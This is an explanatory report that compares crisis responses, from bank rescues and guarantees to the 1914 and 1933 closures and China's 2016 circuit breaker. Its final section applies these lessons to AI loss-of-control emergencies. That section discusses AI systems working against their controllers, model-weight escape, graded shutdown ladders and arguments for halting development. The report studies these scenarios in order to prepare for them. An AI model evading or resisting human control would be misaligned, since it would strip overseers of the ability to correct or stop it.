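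The record sum was never overwhelming compared with what lenders could withdraw, so its failure is weak support for critics of overwhelming force. The creditor banks' agreement succeeded, but the faster payments came on the same day, so nobody can say what either would have done alone. The outcome is close to what the theory of partial support predicts, except that officials here asked the lenders directly not to withdraw.

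They could do so because the creditors were mostly large banks, whose regulators could telephone them. The New York Fed had the same advantage with LTCM nine months later. Reaching an agreement with thousands of bondholders or depositors would have been much harder.

### Ireland, 2008

Irish banks had lent large sums to property developers and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. After Lehman Brothers failed, they began to run out of cash. On the night of September 29, 2008, the Irish government decided to guarantee nearly all the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €400 billion, more than twice the country's annual output.

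This was a clear case of overwhelming force, since it covered almost everything creditors could withdraw. At first it worked. Lenders came back, and some depositors moved money from British banks to Irish ones.

The banks were like the one in the earlier example whose loans are worth 70, but the government had treated them as sound and only short of cash. As property prices collapsed, the state took over Anglo Irish Bank in January 2009, and it eventually put about €64 billion into the banking system, roughly 40 percent of a year's output. As the original guarantee neared its end in September 2010, large amounts of bank debt fell due, and lenders, who by then doubted the government as well as the banks, withdrew again. In November the government accepted an €85 billion rescue program from the European Union and the IMF, partly financed from Ireland's own reserves.

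The guarantee also covered creditors who could not have joined a run. Within weeks of the decision, Laeven and Valencia noted that it included dated subordinated debt, which such guarantees commonly exclude. This debt has a fixed repayment date, and its holders are paid only after other creditors. They can't demand their money early, so guaranteeing debt that was not due for years did little to stop withdrawals, but it prevented Ireland from making those lenders share the losses while the guarantee lasted. The American guarantee of October 2008 covered only newly issued debt.

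Critics of overwhelming force see Ireland as proof that a huge promise can turn private losses into public ones. Advocates can answer that their approach requires a solvent state and that Ireland supplied new capital too slowly. Both replies are fair, but the second is easier to make in hindsight, because Irish officials believed that a major bank might fail within days and didn't know the size of the losses. As a more measured response, the central bank could have lent to the weakest banks while someone examined their loans, with a guarantee for depositors and new lenders if that failed. This would probably have saved some money, but it could not have made the bad loans good, and it might not have kept the other banks' creditors from withdrawing their money for long.

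### What separates the cases

| Case | How much of the system was weak | Cash or losses | Could those responsible pay? | Could officials isolate the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | One fund, in strained markets | Losses, small for its creditors | Yes, the creditors did | Yes |
| Britain, 2022 | LDI funds | Mainly cash | Yes, in pounds | Largely |
| United States, 2023 | A few banks severely, others less so | Both | Yes | Partly |
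| South Korea, 1997 | Most banks and many large companies | Mainly dollars, with losses at home | No, not in dollars | Only with foreign banks' help |
| Ireland, 2008 | Nearly all the main banks | Mainly losses | Only with outside loans | No |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is the ability to pay. The Bank of England could create every pound it offered, but the Bank of Korea needed dollars, which it could not create. The size of the losses mattered relative to the means of whoever had to bear them, and the responses to LTCM and SVB succeeded despite large losses. Protecting depositors in 2023 cost $16.7 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of American annual output, while the Irish rescue cost about 40 percent of Ireland's.

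How much of the financial system was weak also mattered, partly because it determined whether any healthy firms were left to help. Fourteen firms could rescue LTCM, and eleven banks could support First Republic for a few weeks, but Ireland had no group of strong domestic banks to do the same for Anglo Irish.

The two large commitments are evidence against the doctrine of overwhelming force, but to different degrees. Korea's package didn't meet the doctrine's own standard, because the usable money was less than creditors could withdraw. Ireland's guarantee met that standard and still ended badly, so the size of a commitment can't be the only standard. The Irish banks' losses already existed, as they had at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

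None of the three limited successes came in a panic in which most large institutions had heavy losses, so they do not show that small steps would stop one. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities could also expand their measures. The Bank of England could raise its limit and did, and American regulators could protect depositors at a third bank.

Officials can rarely fill in a table like this one during an emergency. In May 2008 the rescue of Bear Stearns would have seemed like a limited measure that worked, but Lehman Brothers failed four months later.

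## What comparisons across many banking crises show

A single rescue rarely settles whether overwhelming force works better than an incremental response, so economists have compared dozens of crises at a time. But the comparison people cite most often covers only two countries.

### Sweden and Japan

Supporters of fast, forceful action often contrast Sweden with Japan. Swedish banks were in serious trouble by September 1991, and in September 1992 the government guaranteed all their debts. Japanese banks began losing money when share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, but Laeven and Valencia note that the banking crisis was not widely recognized until years later. Japan's government did not guarantee all deposits until November 1997.

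Japan seems to have paid heavily for waiting. Honohan and Klingebiel, in *Controlling Fiscal Costs of Banking Crises*, report that Japan had spent about 20 percent of a year's output on its banks by around 2000, while Sweden's bill was among the smallest of the 26 they chart. Homar and van Wijnbergen (2017), in *Bank recapitalization and economic recovery after financial crises*, cite research showing that Japanese banks short of capital kept renewing loans to insolvent firms, much as weak European banks later did for struggling firms.

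The contrast between Sweden and Japan depends on which start date is used for Japan's crisis. Honohan and Klingebiel date it from 1992, while Homar and van Wijnbergen date it from November 1997. By the latter's count, Japan's recession lasted three quarters and Sweden's lasted eight, even though Japan responded slowly.

The guarantees had mixed results in both countries. Swedish banks' emergency borrowing from the central bank fell sharply after the guarantee was announced, but rose again when the currency came under pressure. In Japan, deposits stopped falling, but emergency borrowing kept rising because foreign lenders were still leaving. Sweden also let its currency fall in November 1992, which helped its exporters. With only two countries and at least three differences between them, nobody can tell how much of Sweden's better result came from speed.

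### Why strong responses can look harmful

Adding more countries does not solve the problem by itself, because governments do more in worse crises. Suppose that without a strong response, each of 50 severe crises costs 16 percent of a year's output and each of 50 mild ones costs 4 percent. A strong response halves the loss in either kind. Governments respond strongly in 40 of the severe crises and 10 of the mild ones. The average loss is then 6.8 percent with a strong response and 6.4 percent without one, so a strong response appears to do slight harm even though it halves the loss wherever it is used.

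The crises of 2007 to 2009 show the same pattern. Laeven and Valencia (2012), in *Resolution of Banking Crises*, find that governments put capital into banks at about the time that emergency lending became extensive, about a year sooner than in earlier crises. Yet the median loss of output was 25 percent of a year's output, compared with 20 percent before. Acting faster is unlikely to have caused the larger losses.

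Wealth distorts comparisons in a similar way. Metrick and Schmelzing find that richer countries are more likely to guarantee bank debts and also lose more output after a crisis. A simple comparison would make the guarantees appear to cause losses that may have more to do with the size of rich countries' financial systems.

The lists of crises are also biased. Laeven and Valencia normally count a crisis as systemic only if the government used at least three of six major kinds of intervention, such as nationalizing important banks or guaranteeing their debts. A country that stopped a panic with one well-chosen measure would usually be missing from their list.

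Metrick and Schmelzing built their database partly to find such cases. They started with four existing lists, which together contain 456 crises, and searched historical records for what governments did in each. They also found 768 interventions at times when none of the four lists showed a crisis, and grouped these into 455 "candidate crises". This brought the totals to 911 crises and 1,946 interventions.

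To compare the damage, they projected each country's earlier growth forward and added up the shortfalls in output per person over five years. Compared with years without a crisis, the total shortfall was 17.6 percent of a year's output after the listed crises and 9.2 percent after the candidate crises. Governments may have prevented something worse in the candidate crises. But some of these may have been small crises that earlier researchers overlooked, and others may have been false alarms.

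Metrick and Schmelzing don't try to estimate which interventions reduce losses, because the severity of a crisis affects the choice of intervention. They also searched mainly for interventions, so their database probably misses most panics that faded without help. Supporters of measured steps would especially want to count those panics.

### Comparing similar crises

To compare similar cases, Boissay, Claessens and Villegas (2020), in *Tools for managing banking distress*, study 62 episodes in 29 countries between 1980 and 2016 in which bank shares fell by 30 percent within a year and unusually many banks failed. This definition doesn't depend on the government's response, so it includes many episodes that never became full crises.

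They then pair episodes that had similar warning signs, such as heavy foreign borrowing, sharp falls in house prices or weak banks. This gives 385 pairs. For each pair, they test whether the country that used more measures in the first two years also grew faster from two years before the episode began to three years after.

On average it did, but the results depended on the measure and the year:

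- **Central bank lending** helped when it started in the first year but not in the second. Boissay and colleagues suggest that banks are mainly short of cash at first, while their losses matter more later.
- **Separating bad assets**, usually by moving them into a "bad bank", helped more in the second year, when banks were recognizing their losses.
- **Asset purchases** helped in both years, and more in the second. Each additional program went with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points higher.
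- **Guarantees** had a weaker effect, which was about the same in either year.

No single tool stood out when the trouble had begun with a weak economy. Central banks have few direct ways to fix that.

The 385 pairs provide less evidence than 385 independent comparisons would, because each episode appears in about 12 pairs on average and one unusual country can affect many of them. Two countries with the same warning signs can also suffer shocks of very different sizes. The study leaves out capital injections. Its finding on bad assets conflicts with an earlier study by Cecchetti and colleagues. *Dealing with bank distress* (Adler and Boissay, 2020) cites that earlier study as showing slower recoveries where governments set up companies to manage such assets.

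It counts programs without measuring their size, which is its largest limitation for judging overwhelming force. A government that opens five small lending programs scores higher than one that makes a single unlimited promise. The finding that more measures help is therefore as compatible with rapid escalation as with overwhelming force.

### Guarantees, loans and the public bill

Laeven and Valencia's study of guarantees covers 42 crises, including 14 in which the government explicitly guaranteed the debts or deposits of all banks. They used banks' emergency borrowing from the central bank as a monthly measure of depositors' withdrawals. After such a guarantee, this borrowing grew about 12 percentage points a month more slowly. The effect was clear only when they counted the guarantee from the month after its announcement, probably because the figures for the month of the announcement include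 loans that banks took out before it.

They conclude that credible plans to repair the banks did far more to restore confidence than guarantees did. Their figures only partly support this. In the version of the analysis where guarantees have their clearest effect, repair plans slowed emergency borrowing by about 10 percentage points a month, slightly less than guarantees did.

Honohan and Klingebiel found that 40 banking crises between 1970 and 2000 cost governments an average of 12.8 percent of a year's output. They recorded whether each government had been strict or accommodating on several policies, and they controlled for high interest rates and falling share prices. Their main model implies the following increases in cost.

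| Accommodating policy | Increase in public cost |
|---|---|
| Emergency lending that lasts over a year and exceeds the banks' total capital | 165% |
| Letting insolvent banks stay open | 121% |
| Suspending or not fully applying other bank rules | 119% |
| Injecting capital repeatedly | 112% |
| Unlimited guarantees, stated or implied | 56% |
| Public debt relief for borrowers | 51% |

These results don't clearly favor either side. Unlimited guarantees and open-ended lending, the main tools of overwhelming force, were both associated with higher costs. But so were leaving insolvent banks open and adding capital in installments, which are typical failings of a timid response. Honohan and Klingebiel's "strict" government acts decisively on failing banks but gives their creditors less protection.

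Costly crises may also have caused governments to adopt these policies. Honohan and Klingebiel tested for this by predicting each government's emergency lending and guarantees from its level of corruption, its legal tradition and the year the crisis began. The results barely changed. But the test is weak because corruption can increase bank losses directly, and some years, such as 1997, produced unusually severe crises.

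Laeven and Valencia also found that guarantees were associated with higher costs, but mostly when governments issued them in severe crises after heavy emergency lending. Once they controlled for those combinations, guarantees no longer added significantly to costs. Finland, Honduras and Sweden all used guarantees and kept costs fairly low.

The higher spending doesn't seem to have led to faster recoveries. Honohan and Klingebiel found no such benefit from any accommodating policy, and prolonged emergency lending was associated with larger losses of output. This need not contradict the finding that central bank lending helps in the first year, because they counted only lending that lasted more than a year. Together, the results suggest that emergency loans are useful early on but become a costly way to avoid dealing with losses.

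### Why capital may shorten recessions

Homar and van Wijnbergen explain why a bank short of capital may hold back a recovery even without a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 95. It has good loans that will pay 80 and a bad loan that has a one in four chance of paying 20 and will otherwise pay nothing. The bank could instead call in the bad loan now and lend the proceeds to a healthier firm, which would pay 10 for certain.

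Ending the loan is better for the economy, because a sure 10 is worth more than an average of 5. But the bank would then have only 90, and its shareholders would get nothing. If the bank keeps the loan, they have a one in four chance of getting 5, so the bank keeps it. A guarantee would stop depositors from leaving, but it would not change this choice.

If the government puts in 6 of capital and the bank uses it to repay depositors, the bank owes 89. Ending the loan then leaves 1 for shareholders, while keeping it gives them an average of 2.75, so the bank still gambles. With 10 of capital, the bank owes 85. Ending the loan leaves shareholders 5, compared with an average of 3.75 from keeping it, so the bank ends it. An injection below about 8.3 doesn't change the bank's behavior. Research on Japan supports this, finding that banks that remained weak after receiving public capital sometimes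 lent more to failing firms.

To test the theory, Homar and van Wijnbergen collected data on 69 systemic crises between 1980 and 2014, 11 of which had no recession. They estimate that substantial capital injections shortened mild recessions from about 5 quarters to 3. For severe recessions, the estimated reduction was from 14 quarters to 6 in crises after 2007, and from about 7 to 4 in earlier ones. They found no significant effect from guarantees, and emergency lending helped in only one version of the analysis.

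The method accounts for governments being more likely to inject capital after a worse initial shock, but it assumes that later news doesn't affect the decision, which is doubtful. A recession also ends only once, so the recovery always comes after any capital injection made during it. Comparing the quarters before and after the injection will therefore tend to exaggerate its effect. The model accounts for how long each recession has lasted, but this probably corrects only part of the exaggeration. It is more believable that capital injections shorten recessions than that they shorten them by two years.

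### Do banks fail from panic or from losses?

If Correia and colleagues are right that most failed American banks were insolvent, emergency loans could not have saved them. In the historical data, creditors of failed banks recovered about 75 percent of their claims on average. A bank with that recovery rate could have been solvent only if closing it destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its remaining assets.

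Before federal deposit insurance, bank examiners also mostly blamed failures on losses, fraud or economic shocks, and rarely named withdrawals as the main cause except in the Great Depression. According to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, failing banks had often grown rapidly beforehand, usually through aggressive lending. Such warning signs made failures predictable, so Correia and colleagues think many depositors were slow to notice trouble and ran only when the bank was already failing.

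The most famous supposed victim of panic was the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930. The economist Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank". Later researchers found that it had made unusually large property loans in a falling market and had used fraud to hide its weakness. They also found that examiners had known about its problems well before it failed.

A government that wants to act forcefully on insolvent banks therefore has to supply capital or close them, instead of lending them more. Runs also do more economic damage when the banks are weak. In their study of runs with and without failure, Correia and colleagues find that runs on weak banks led to much larger falls in local lending and manufacturing than runs on strong ones.

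This evidence is weaker for the rare, system-wide panics to which Geithner's doctrine applies. Studying banks one by one cannot easily show whether a general panic caused their losses. Correia and colleagues accept that runs may matter much more in the most severe crises. Strong banks survived with help from other banks, and that help may also disappear in a general panic.

### Speed, size and type

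**Speed** has the most consistent support, especially speed in dealing with losses. Laeven and Valencia partly credit swift action for the lower direct cost of the crises of 2007 to 2009, which was about 5 percent of a year's output compared with 10 percent in earlier crises, although low interest rates and government spending also helped. But these studies measure delay in quarters or years. In 45 percent of the episodes that Adler and Boissay examined, governments went the whole first year without using any of the tools the study tracks. A government that began with small steps and escalated within two months would count as fast in this data. So the studies show that waiting a year is harmful, but not that officials must commit everything in the first week.

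The evidence on **size** is much thinner. Adler and Boissay say that figures for the size of programs are often missing and hard to compare, because banks may use one program fully and barely touch another of the same size. Capital injections are the main exception. In Homar and van Wijnbergen's full sample, each additional injection worth 1 percent of bank assets roughly doubled the chance that a recession would end in a given quarter, though this estimate has the same timing problem as their main result. Together, this estimate and the high cost of repeated injections favor giving banks enough capital the first time. None of these studies compares the government's commitment with the amount that creditors could withdraw, so none directly tests the doctrine of overwhelming force.

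The right type of measure depends on whether banks lack cash or capital. Central bank loans are most useful in the first year, and capital is the better remedy once losses are large. Guarantees are harder to judge because the studies measure different things. They can slow withdrawals within a few months, but there is little evidence that they shorten recessions. Their main value may be to give officials time to find the losses and decide who will bear them. Guarantees can be very expensive if the losses turn out to be very large, as they did in Ireland.

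## Closing banks and markets in an emergency

Most of the measures described so far keep banks and markets open, but authorities can also stop a run by closing them. This gives authorities time to look for losses without paying everyone who wants their money out. Stopping withdrawals can prevent runs in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but in practice some closures have ended panics and others have started them.

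### The New York Stock Exchange, 1914

When war broke out in Europe at the end of July 1914, European investors owned large amounts of American shares and bonds. They could sell these in New York for checks on American banks, then demand gold for the checks. The banks did not have enough gold to pay everyone. Congress had created the Federal Reserve the previous December, but its regional banks had not yet opened.

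*Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber, 2003) describes how the New York Stock Exchange came to close. Its average of 50 shares fell by 8 percent on July 30, but the next morning's New York Times reported that leading bankers saw no need to close the Exchange. At 9:30 the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. passed on a suggestion from Treasury Secretary William McAdoo that it should close. The Exchange's board voted to do so less than 15 minutes before trading was due to start, and it stayed closed for more than four months.

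McAdoo also had a supply of emergency money. A 1908 law let groups of banks exchange their assets for special banknotes, and on August 4 Congress raised the limit to more than $1 billion. Banks used less than $400 million. The notes satisfied Americans who wanted cash, but foreigners wanted gold, and closing the Exchange took away their easiest way of getting it. Silber, an economist at New York University, gives the notes most of the credit for preventing a panic.

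He doubts that share prices would have collapsed without the closure. Henry Noble, the Exchange's president, wrote in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis* (1915) that the closure had prevented a "ruinous collapse". But a smaller New York exchange opened for half an hour on July 31, and of the six stocks that traded, two rose, two fell and two did not change. Brokers soon began trading in the street, where prices in late August were about the same as on July 30. Because few shares changed hands in that half hour and Europeans could not easily use the street market, this is stronger evidence that the danger had passed by September than that it never existed.

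Silber thinks McAdoo kept the Exchange closed to protect the country's gold until the Federal Reserve was operating, though he infers this mostly from the timing and newspaper reports. The price of the British pound showed how great the risk of losing gold still was. A pound contained about $4.87 worth of gold, and once it cost more than about $4.90, people who owed money in London found it cheaper to ship gold than to buy pounds. The price stayed above that level for most of the autumn and fell below it in mid-November. The regional Federal Reserve Banks opened on November 16. The Exchange resumed trading in bonds on November 28, in shares with few foreign owners on December 12 and in all shares on December 15.

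### The bank holiday of March 1933

On February 14, 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) explains that this started a national panic. People elsewhere took it as proof that banks were unsafe and had reason to fear that their own state would close its banks next. In the four weeks to March 8, the currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. By March 4, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had closed or restricted at least some of its banks.

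On Sunday, March 5, Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to stop all business for four days, starting Monday. American banks had refused to pay out cash in earlier panics, but the entire payments system had never stopped.

On March 9 Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt extended the closure by three days. The Act let the government put capital into banks and place weak ones under official control. It also let the Federal Reserve Banks issue emergency notes backed by commercial banks' assets. Ordinary notes had to be backed by gold worth 40 percent of their value, and by March 3 the New York Fed's gold ratio had fallen to 24 percent.

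The Treasury then had only days to decide which of thousands of banks could reopen. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought nobody could separate the sound banks from the unsound so quickly. Another historian of the crisis, Wigmore, pointed out that officials had no standards for choosing among the banks and little current information.

On the evening of March 12, Roosevelt explained the plan in a 15-minute radio address. He said that only sound banks would reopen and that money would be safer in one of them than "under the mattress". Banks in the 12 cities with Federal Reserve Banks would open on Monday, those in other large banking centers on Tuesday, and those in smaller places from Wednesday.

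When the banks opened, people lined up to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two thirds of the increase in their cash holdings since early February. On March 15, the first day of share trading since the closure, the Dow Jones index rose 15 percent.

### Why depositors came back

Silber argues that the Act and the promise of unlimited currency amounted to full deposit insurance. Any reopened bank could turn its assets into cash at the Federal Reserve, so its depositors had no reason to rush to withdraw their money. A cautious Federal Reserve Bank might still refuse risky assets, so on March 11 Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses on loans against them. The New York Fed's minutes described the Federal Reserve Banks as "in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks". On March 13 the New York Times reported that some bankers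 interpreted the law the same way.

If Silber is right, the closure gave the government a week to prepare, and overwhelming force ended the panic when the banks reopened. The promise also cost little to keep, because so much cash came back that bankers expected to need few of the new notes. The promise protected deposits of any size, whereas the federal insurance that began in 1934 covered only the first $2,500.

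The newspaper reports show what bankers believed, but most depositors did not read the New York Times and may have been influenced more by Roosevelt's address. Share prices may also have risen because Congress was giving Roosevelt power to cut federal spending that same week. Temin and Wigmore attribute the later recovery in share prices to his decision to let the dollar fall. The return of currency is better evidence because it shows directly what people thought of the banks. Treasury rules let banks refuse withdrawals by suspected hoarders, which could explain why people took out little cash but not why they brought so much in.

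### Indonesia's partial closure, 1997

On November 1, 1997, Indonesia closed 16 private banks under a rescue program agreed with the IMF. They held at most about 3 percent of the banking system's assets. *Indonesia* (Enoch, Baldwin and colleagues, 2001) gives the account of IMF economists who worked on the crisis. Examiners had judged 26 private banks insolvent, but the central bank had signed rescue agreements with the owners of 10 of them and could not legally close those 10. It kept the agreements secret, so the public saw some insolvent banks close and others stay open, with no explanation.

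The government protected only small deposits at the closed banks. Sources differ on whether the limit was 10 million or 20 million rupiah (about $3,000 or $6,000). Either limit fully covered roughly nine in ten depositors but less than a quarter of the money. Large depositors at other banks could now see that they might lose money if their own bank closed.

At first the closures looked like a success. *Bank closures a good sign* (Williams, 1997) reported that the currency rose strongly while angry customers gathered outside the closed branches. But President Suharto's son, who had a stake in one of the closed banks, soon resumed its business through another bank. The finance minister first said that every insolvent bank would close, then said that no more would. By mid-December, 154 banks with half of the system's assets had lost deposits.

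South Korea's worsening crisis, the falling rupiah and Suharto's illness contributed along with the closures. In November, people doubted particular banks more than the whole banking system. An IMF evaluation notes that they mostly moved their rupiah deposits to state banks, foreign banks and large private ones.

A second round of interventions, in April 1998, covered far more of the banking system than the November round but caused much less alarm. The government had guaranteed all bank deposits and debts in late January. On April 4 it took over seven banks with about 16 percent of the system's assets and closed seven small ones. This time officials applied the same criteria to every bank, moved the closed banks' deposits to a state bank over the weekend and ran a professional publicity campaign. A few runs followed but soon faded. However, most of the banks involved, measured by assets,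 stayed open under new managers, so the April episode is better evidence about how to intervene than about closing large banks.

### China's circuit breaker, 2016

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move by a preset amount. American exchanges adopted one after the stock market crash of 1987, and China introduced its own at the start of 2016. Under China's rules, trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 percent.

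The index reached both limits on the first day. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), the first pause came at about 1:13 p.m., and prices plunged again when trading resumed. Three days later the market closed after 13 minutes, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

A spokesman for the regulator said that the circuit breaker had done more harm than good, though it had not been the main reason for the slump (Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016)). Investors had other reasons to sell, such as the approaching end of a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders. But the limits were very tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a Bank of Finland institute, calculates that the rule would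 have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

### The rush before a halt

If investors know how far prices must fall to halt trading, they have a reason to sell before that happens. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". In the model, investors become less willing to hold shares as the limit gets closer, because they cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives. Prices must then fall further to attract buyers.

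Suppose an investor would give up 2 percent of the value of her shares to avoid being stuck with them overnight. If she sees a 10 percent chance that trading will stop for the day, the risk costs her 0.2 percent. Once the index is down 6 percent, she sees a 50 percent chance, and the risk costs her 1 percent. She will now accept a price about 0.8 percent lower, even without other news. If enough investors do the same, the index drops almost to the 7 percent limit and a halt becomes even more likely.

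Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades in American share index futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market approached a limit, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely and volatility rose at an increasing rate.

Evidence from the four American halts of March 2020 is more favorable to circuit breakers. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more volatile prices immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges advised by trading firms, concluded in a 2021 report that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm,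 though its members were judging their own rules. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Three of the four American halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, which left little time for a rush to sell. The American limits are also further apart. Trading pauses for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 percent and again after 13 percent, and it stops for the day only after 20 percent. In China, a further fall of 2 percentage points after the first pause closed the market.

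### What makes a halt work

A halt has to cover every bank or market that people might rush to pull their money from. Michigan's bank closure and Indonesia's first round of closures left people free to withdraw from similar banks that were still open, which Roosevelt's national closure prevented. But wide coverage is not enough. China halted its whole stock market, but when trading resumed 15 minutes later, investors faced the same risks as before, plus the threat of a longer halt.

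People also need to know how the halt will end. Roosevelt missed his first deadline without causing alarm, but he gave depositors a timetable and a reason to feel safe before the banks opened. McAdoo never announced a date for reopening the Stock Exchange. He probably didn't need one, because investors who badly needed to sell could use the street market, and banks had emergency notes for customers who wanted cash.

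Finally, reopening should follow a check that people believe. The inspections of 1933 were too hurried to deserve much trust on their own, so their credibility depended on the Federal Reserve's obligation to back every bank that passed. The stress tests of 2009 were much more thorough, but they also depended on a promise of public money. In Indonesia, officials had examined the banks but would not explain why some insolvent ones stayed open.

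Announcing when a halt will begin is riskier than announcing how it will end. The 1914 closure came with almost no warning, so investors had no time to sell first. A rule that sets exactly when trading will stop is more predictable and harder for officials to abuse, but it can cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. AI circuit breakers might have the same problem.

Unlike a credible guarantee, even a successful closure does harm from the first hour, because people cannot reach their money. In 1914 stockbrokers lost most of their income for over four months. In 1933 the whole country went a week without normal banking, and many depositors waited much longer. The first round of licensing ended on April 12 with 4,215 banks still closed. They held nearly $4 billion of deposits, equal to about two thirds of all the currency then in circulation.

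## How far the financial lessons apply to AI emergencies

People who plan for AI emergencies disagree in much the same way as people who fight bank runs. Some favor graded measures, which are steps of increasing severity that don't shut down all the systems concerned. Others favor a decisive halt, which stops all those systems, or all work on developing them, without trying smaller steps first. Both groups worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

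### Plans for graded measures

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial losses of control. An accident might, for example, involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Gruetzemacher would handle such accidents with circuit breakers that trip automatically, cut the links between systems and allow a quick reset. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to control it. Officials would then escalate through planned steps, with progressively more senior people authorizing each one, and keep every step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

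Both kinds of response come in three classes.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than one data center | Automatic shut-off switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing power |
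| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production |

A Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control altogether. As a general rule, officials should use a class of measures only once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would.

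Gruetzemacher also notices a gap in this ladder. If closing one data center couldn't contain an incident, the incident would probably involve many systems or many copies of one system, so the next step is unlikely to be closing two or three. This makes an incremental response harder, because it works best when each step is only somewhat larger than the last.

The plan does not cover how officials would detect and confirm an emergency. This is a serious omission because other researchers find that existing arrangements are weakest there. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate.

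In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for near misses and for harm that built up from many small incidents.

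Gomez and colleagues also found that current laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues propose acting before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They cite as precedent the rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

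China's official planning is also graded. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines with four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues think preparation is the weak point, and want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

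### The argument for halting first

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI now rather than wait for an emergency. They doubt that a clear warning will come, because systems too weak to escape human control give ambiguous signs of danger, which people can explain away. Later signs may be a little worse, but by then people are used to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has essentially lost once a system far more capable than people is working against it.

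A weaker system might cause an obvious disaster first, but people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the idea of learning from each step. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could find the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft because they understood every component. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behavior to a faulty part. Instead, they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. If this is right, an incremental response is much less appealing, because officials would see that a measure had failed without finding out why.

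Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. His company would lose a great deal from a pause, but the risk that other countries would get ahead is a real difficulty for anyone who proposes one.

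The events of 2026 count partly against the prediction that people will ignore warnings. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. By December, Congress had three serious bills to consider. None would halt AI development, so the warnings have moved politicians part of the way toward what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

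The two positions are partly about different moments. Gruetzemacher plans for what to do after a loss of control, and accepts that no response will help if regaining control is impossible. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks preparation can keep more emergencies recoverable. One of his examples is giving people at power plants physical shutdown controls that nobody can override by computer. Neither side can cite a real loss of control on this scale as evidence.

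### What AI policy has borrowed from finance

International banking rules, known as the Basel rules, make banks hold more capital when their assets are riskier. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for the AI systems that companies use internally. Regulators would estimate how much damage a system could do by multiplying three numbers:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

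C measures the computing power used to train the model. A measures how independently it can act, and R how many other systems and people it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 100, A is 0.5 and R is 0.2, their product is 10. If the company connects the model to many more systems, raising R to 0.8, the product rises to 40. The company would then have to test the model more, accept more audits or restrict its access to networks.

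Mehta would also weight hours of testing by their quality. With his illustrative weights, 100 hours of fully independent testing count as 100 if the testers can examine the model's inner workings, but as 20 if they can only send it questions and read the answers.

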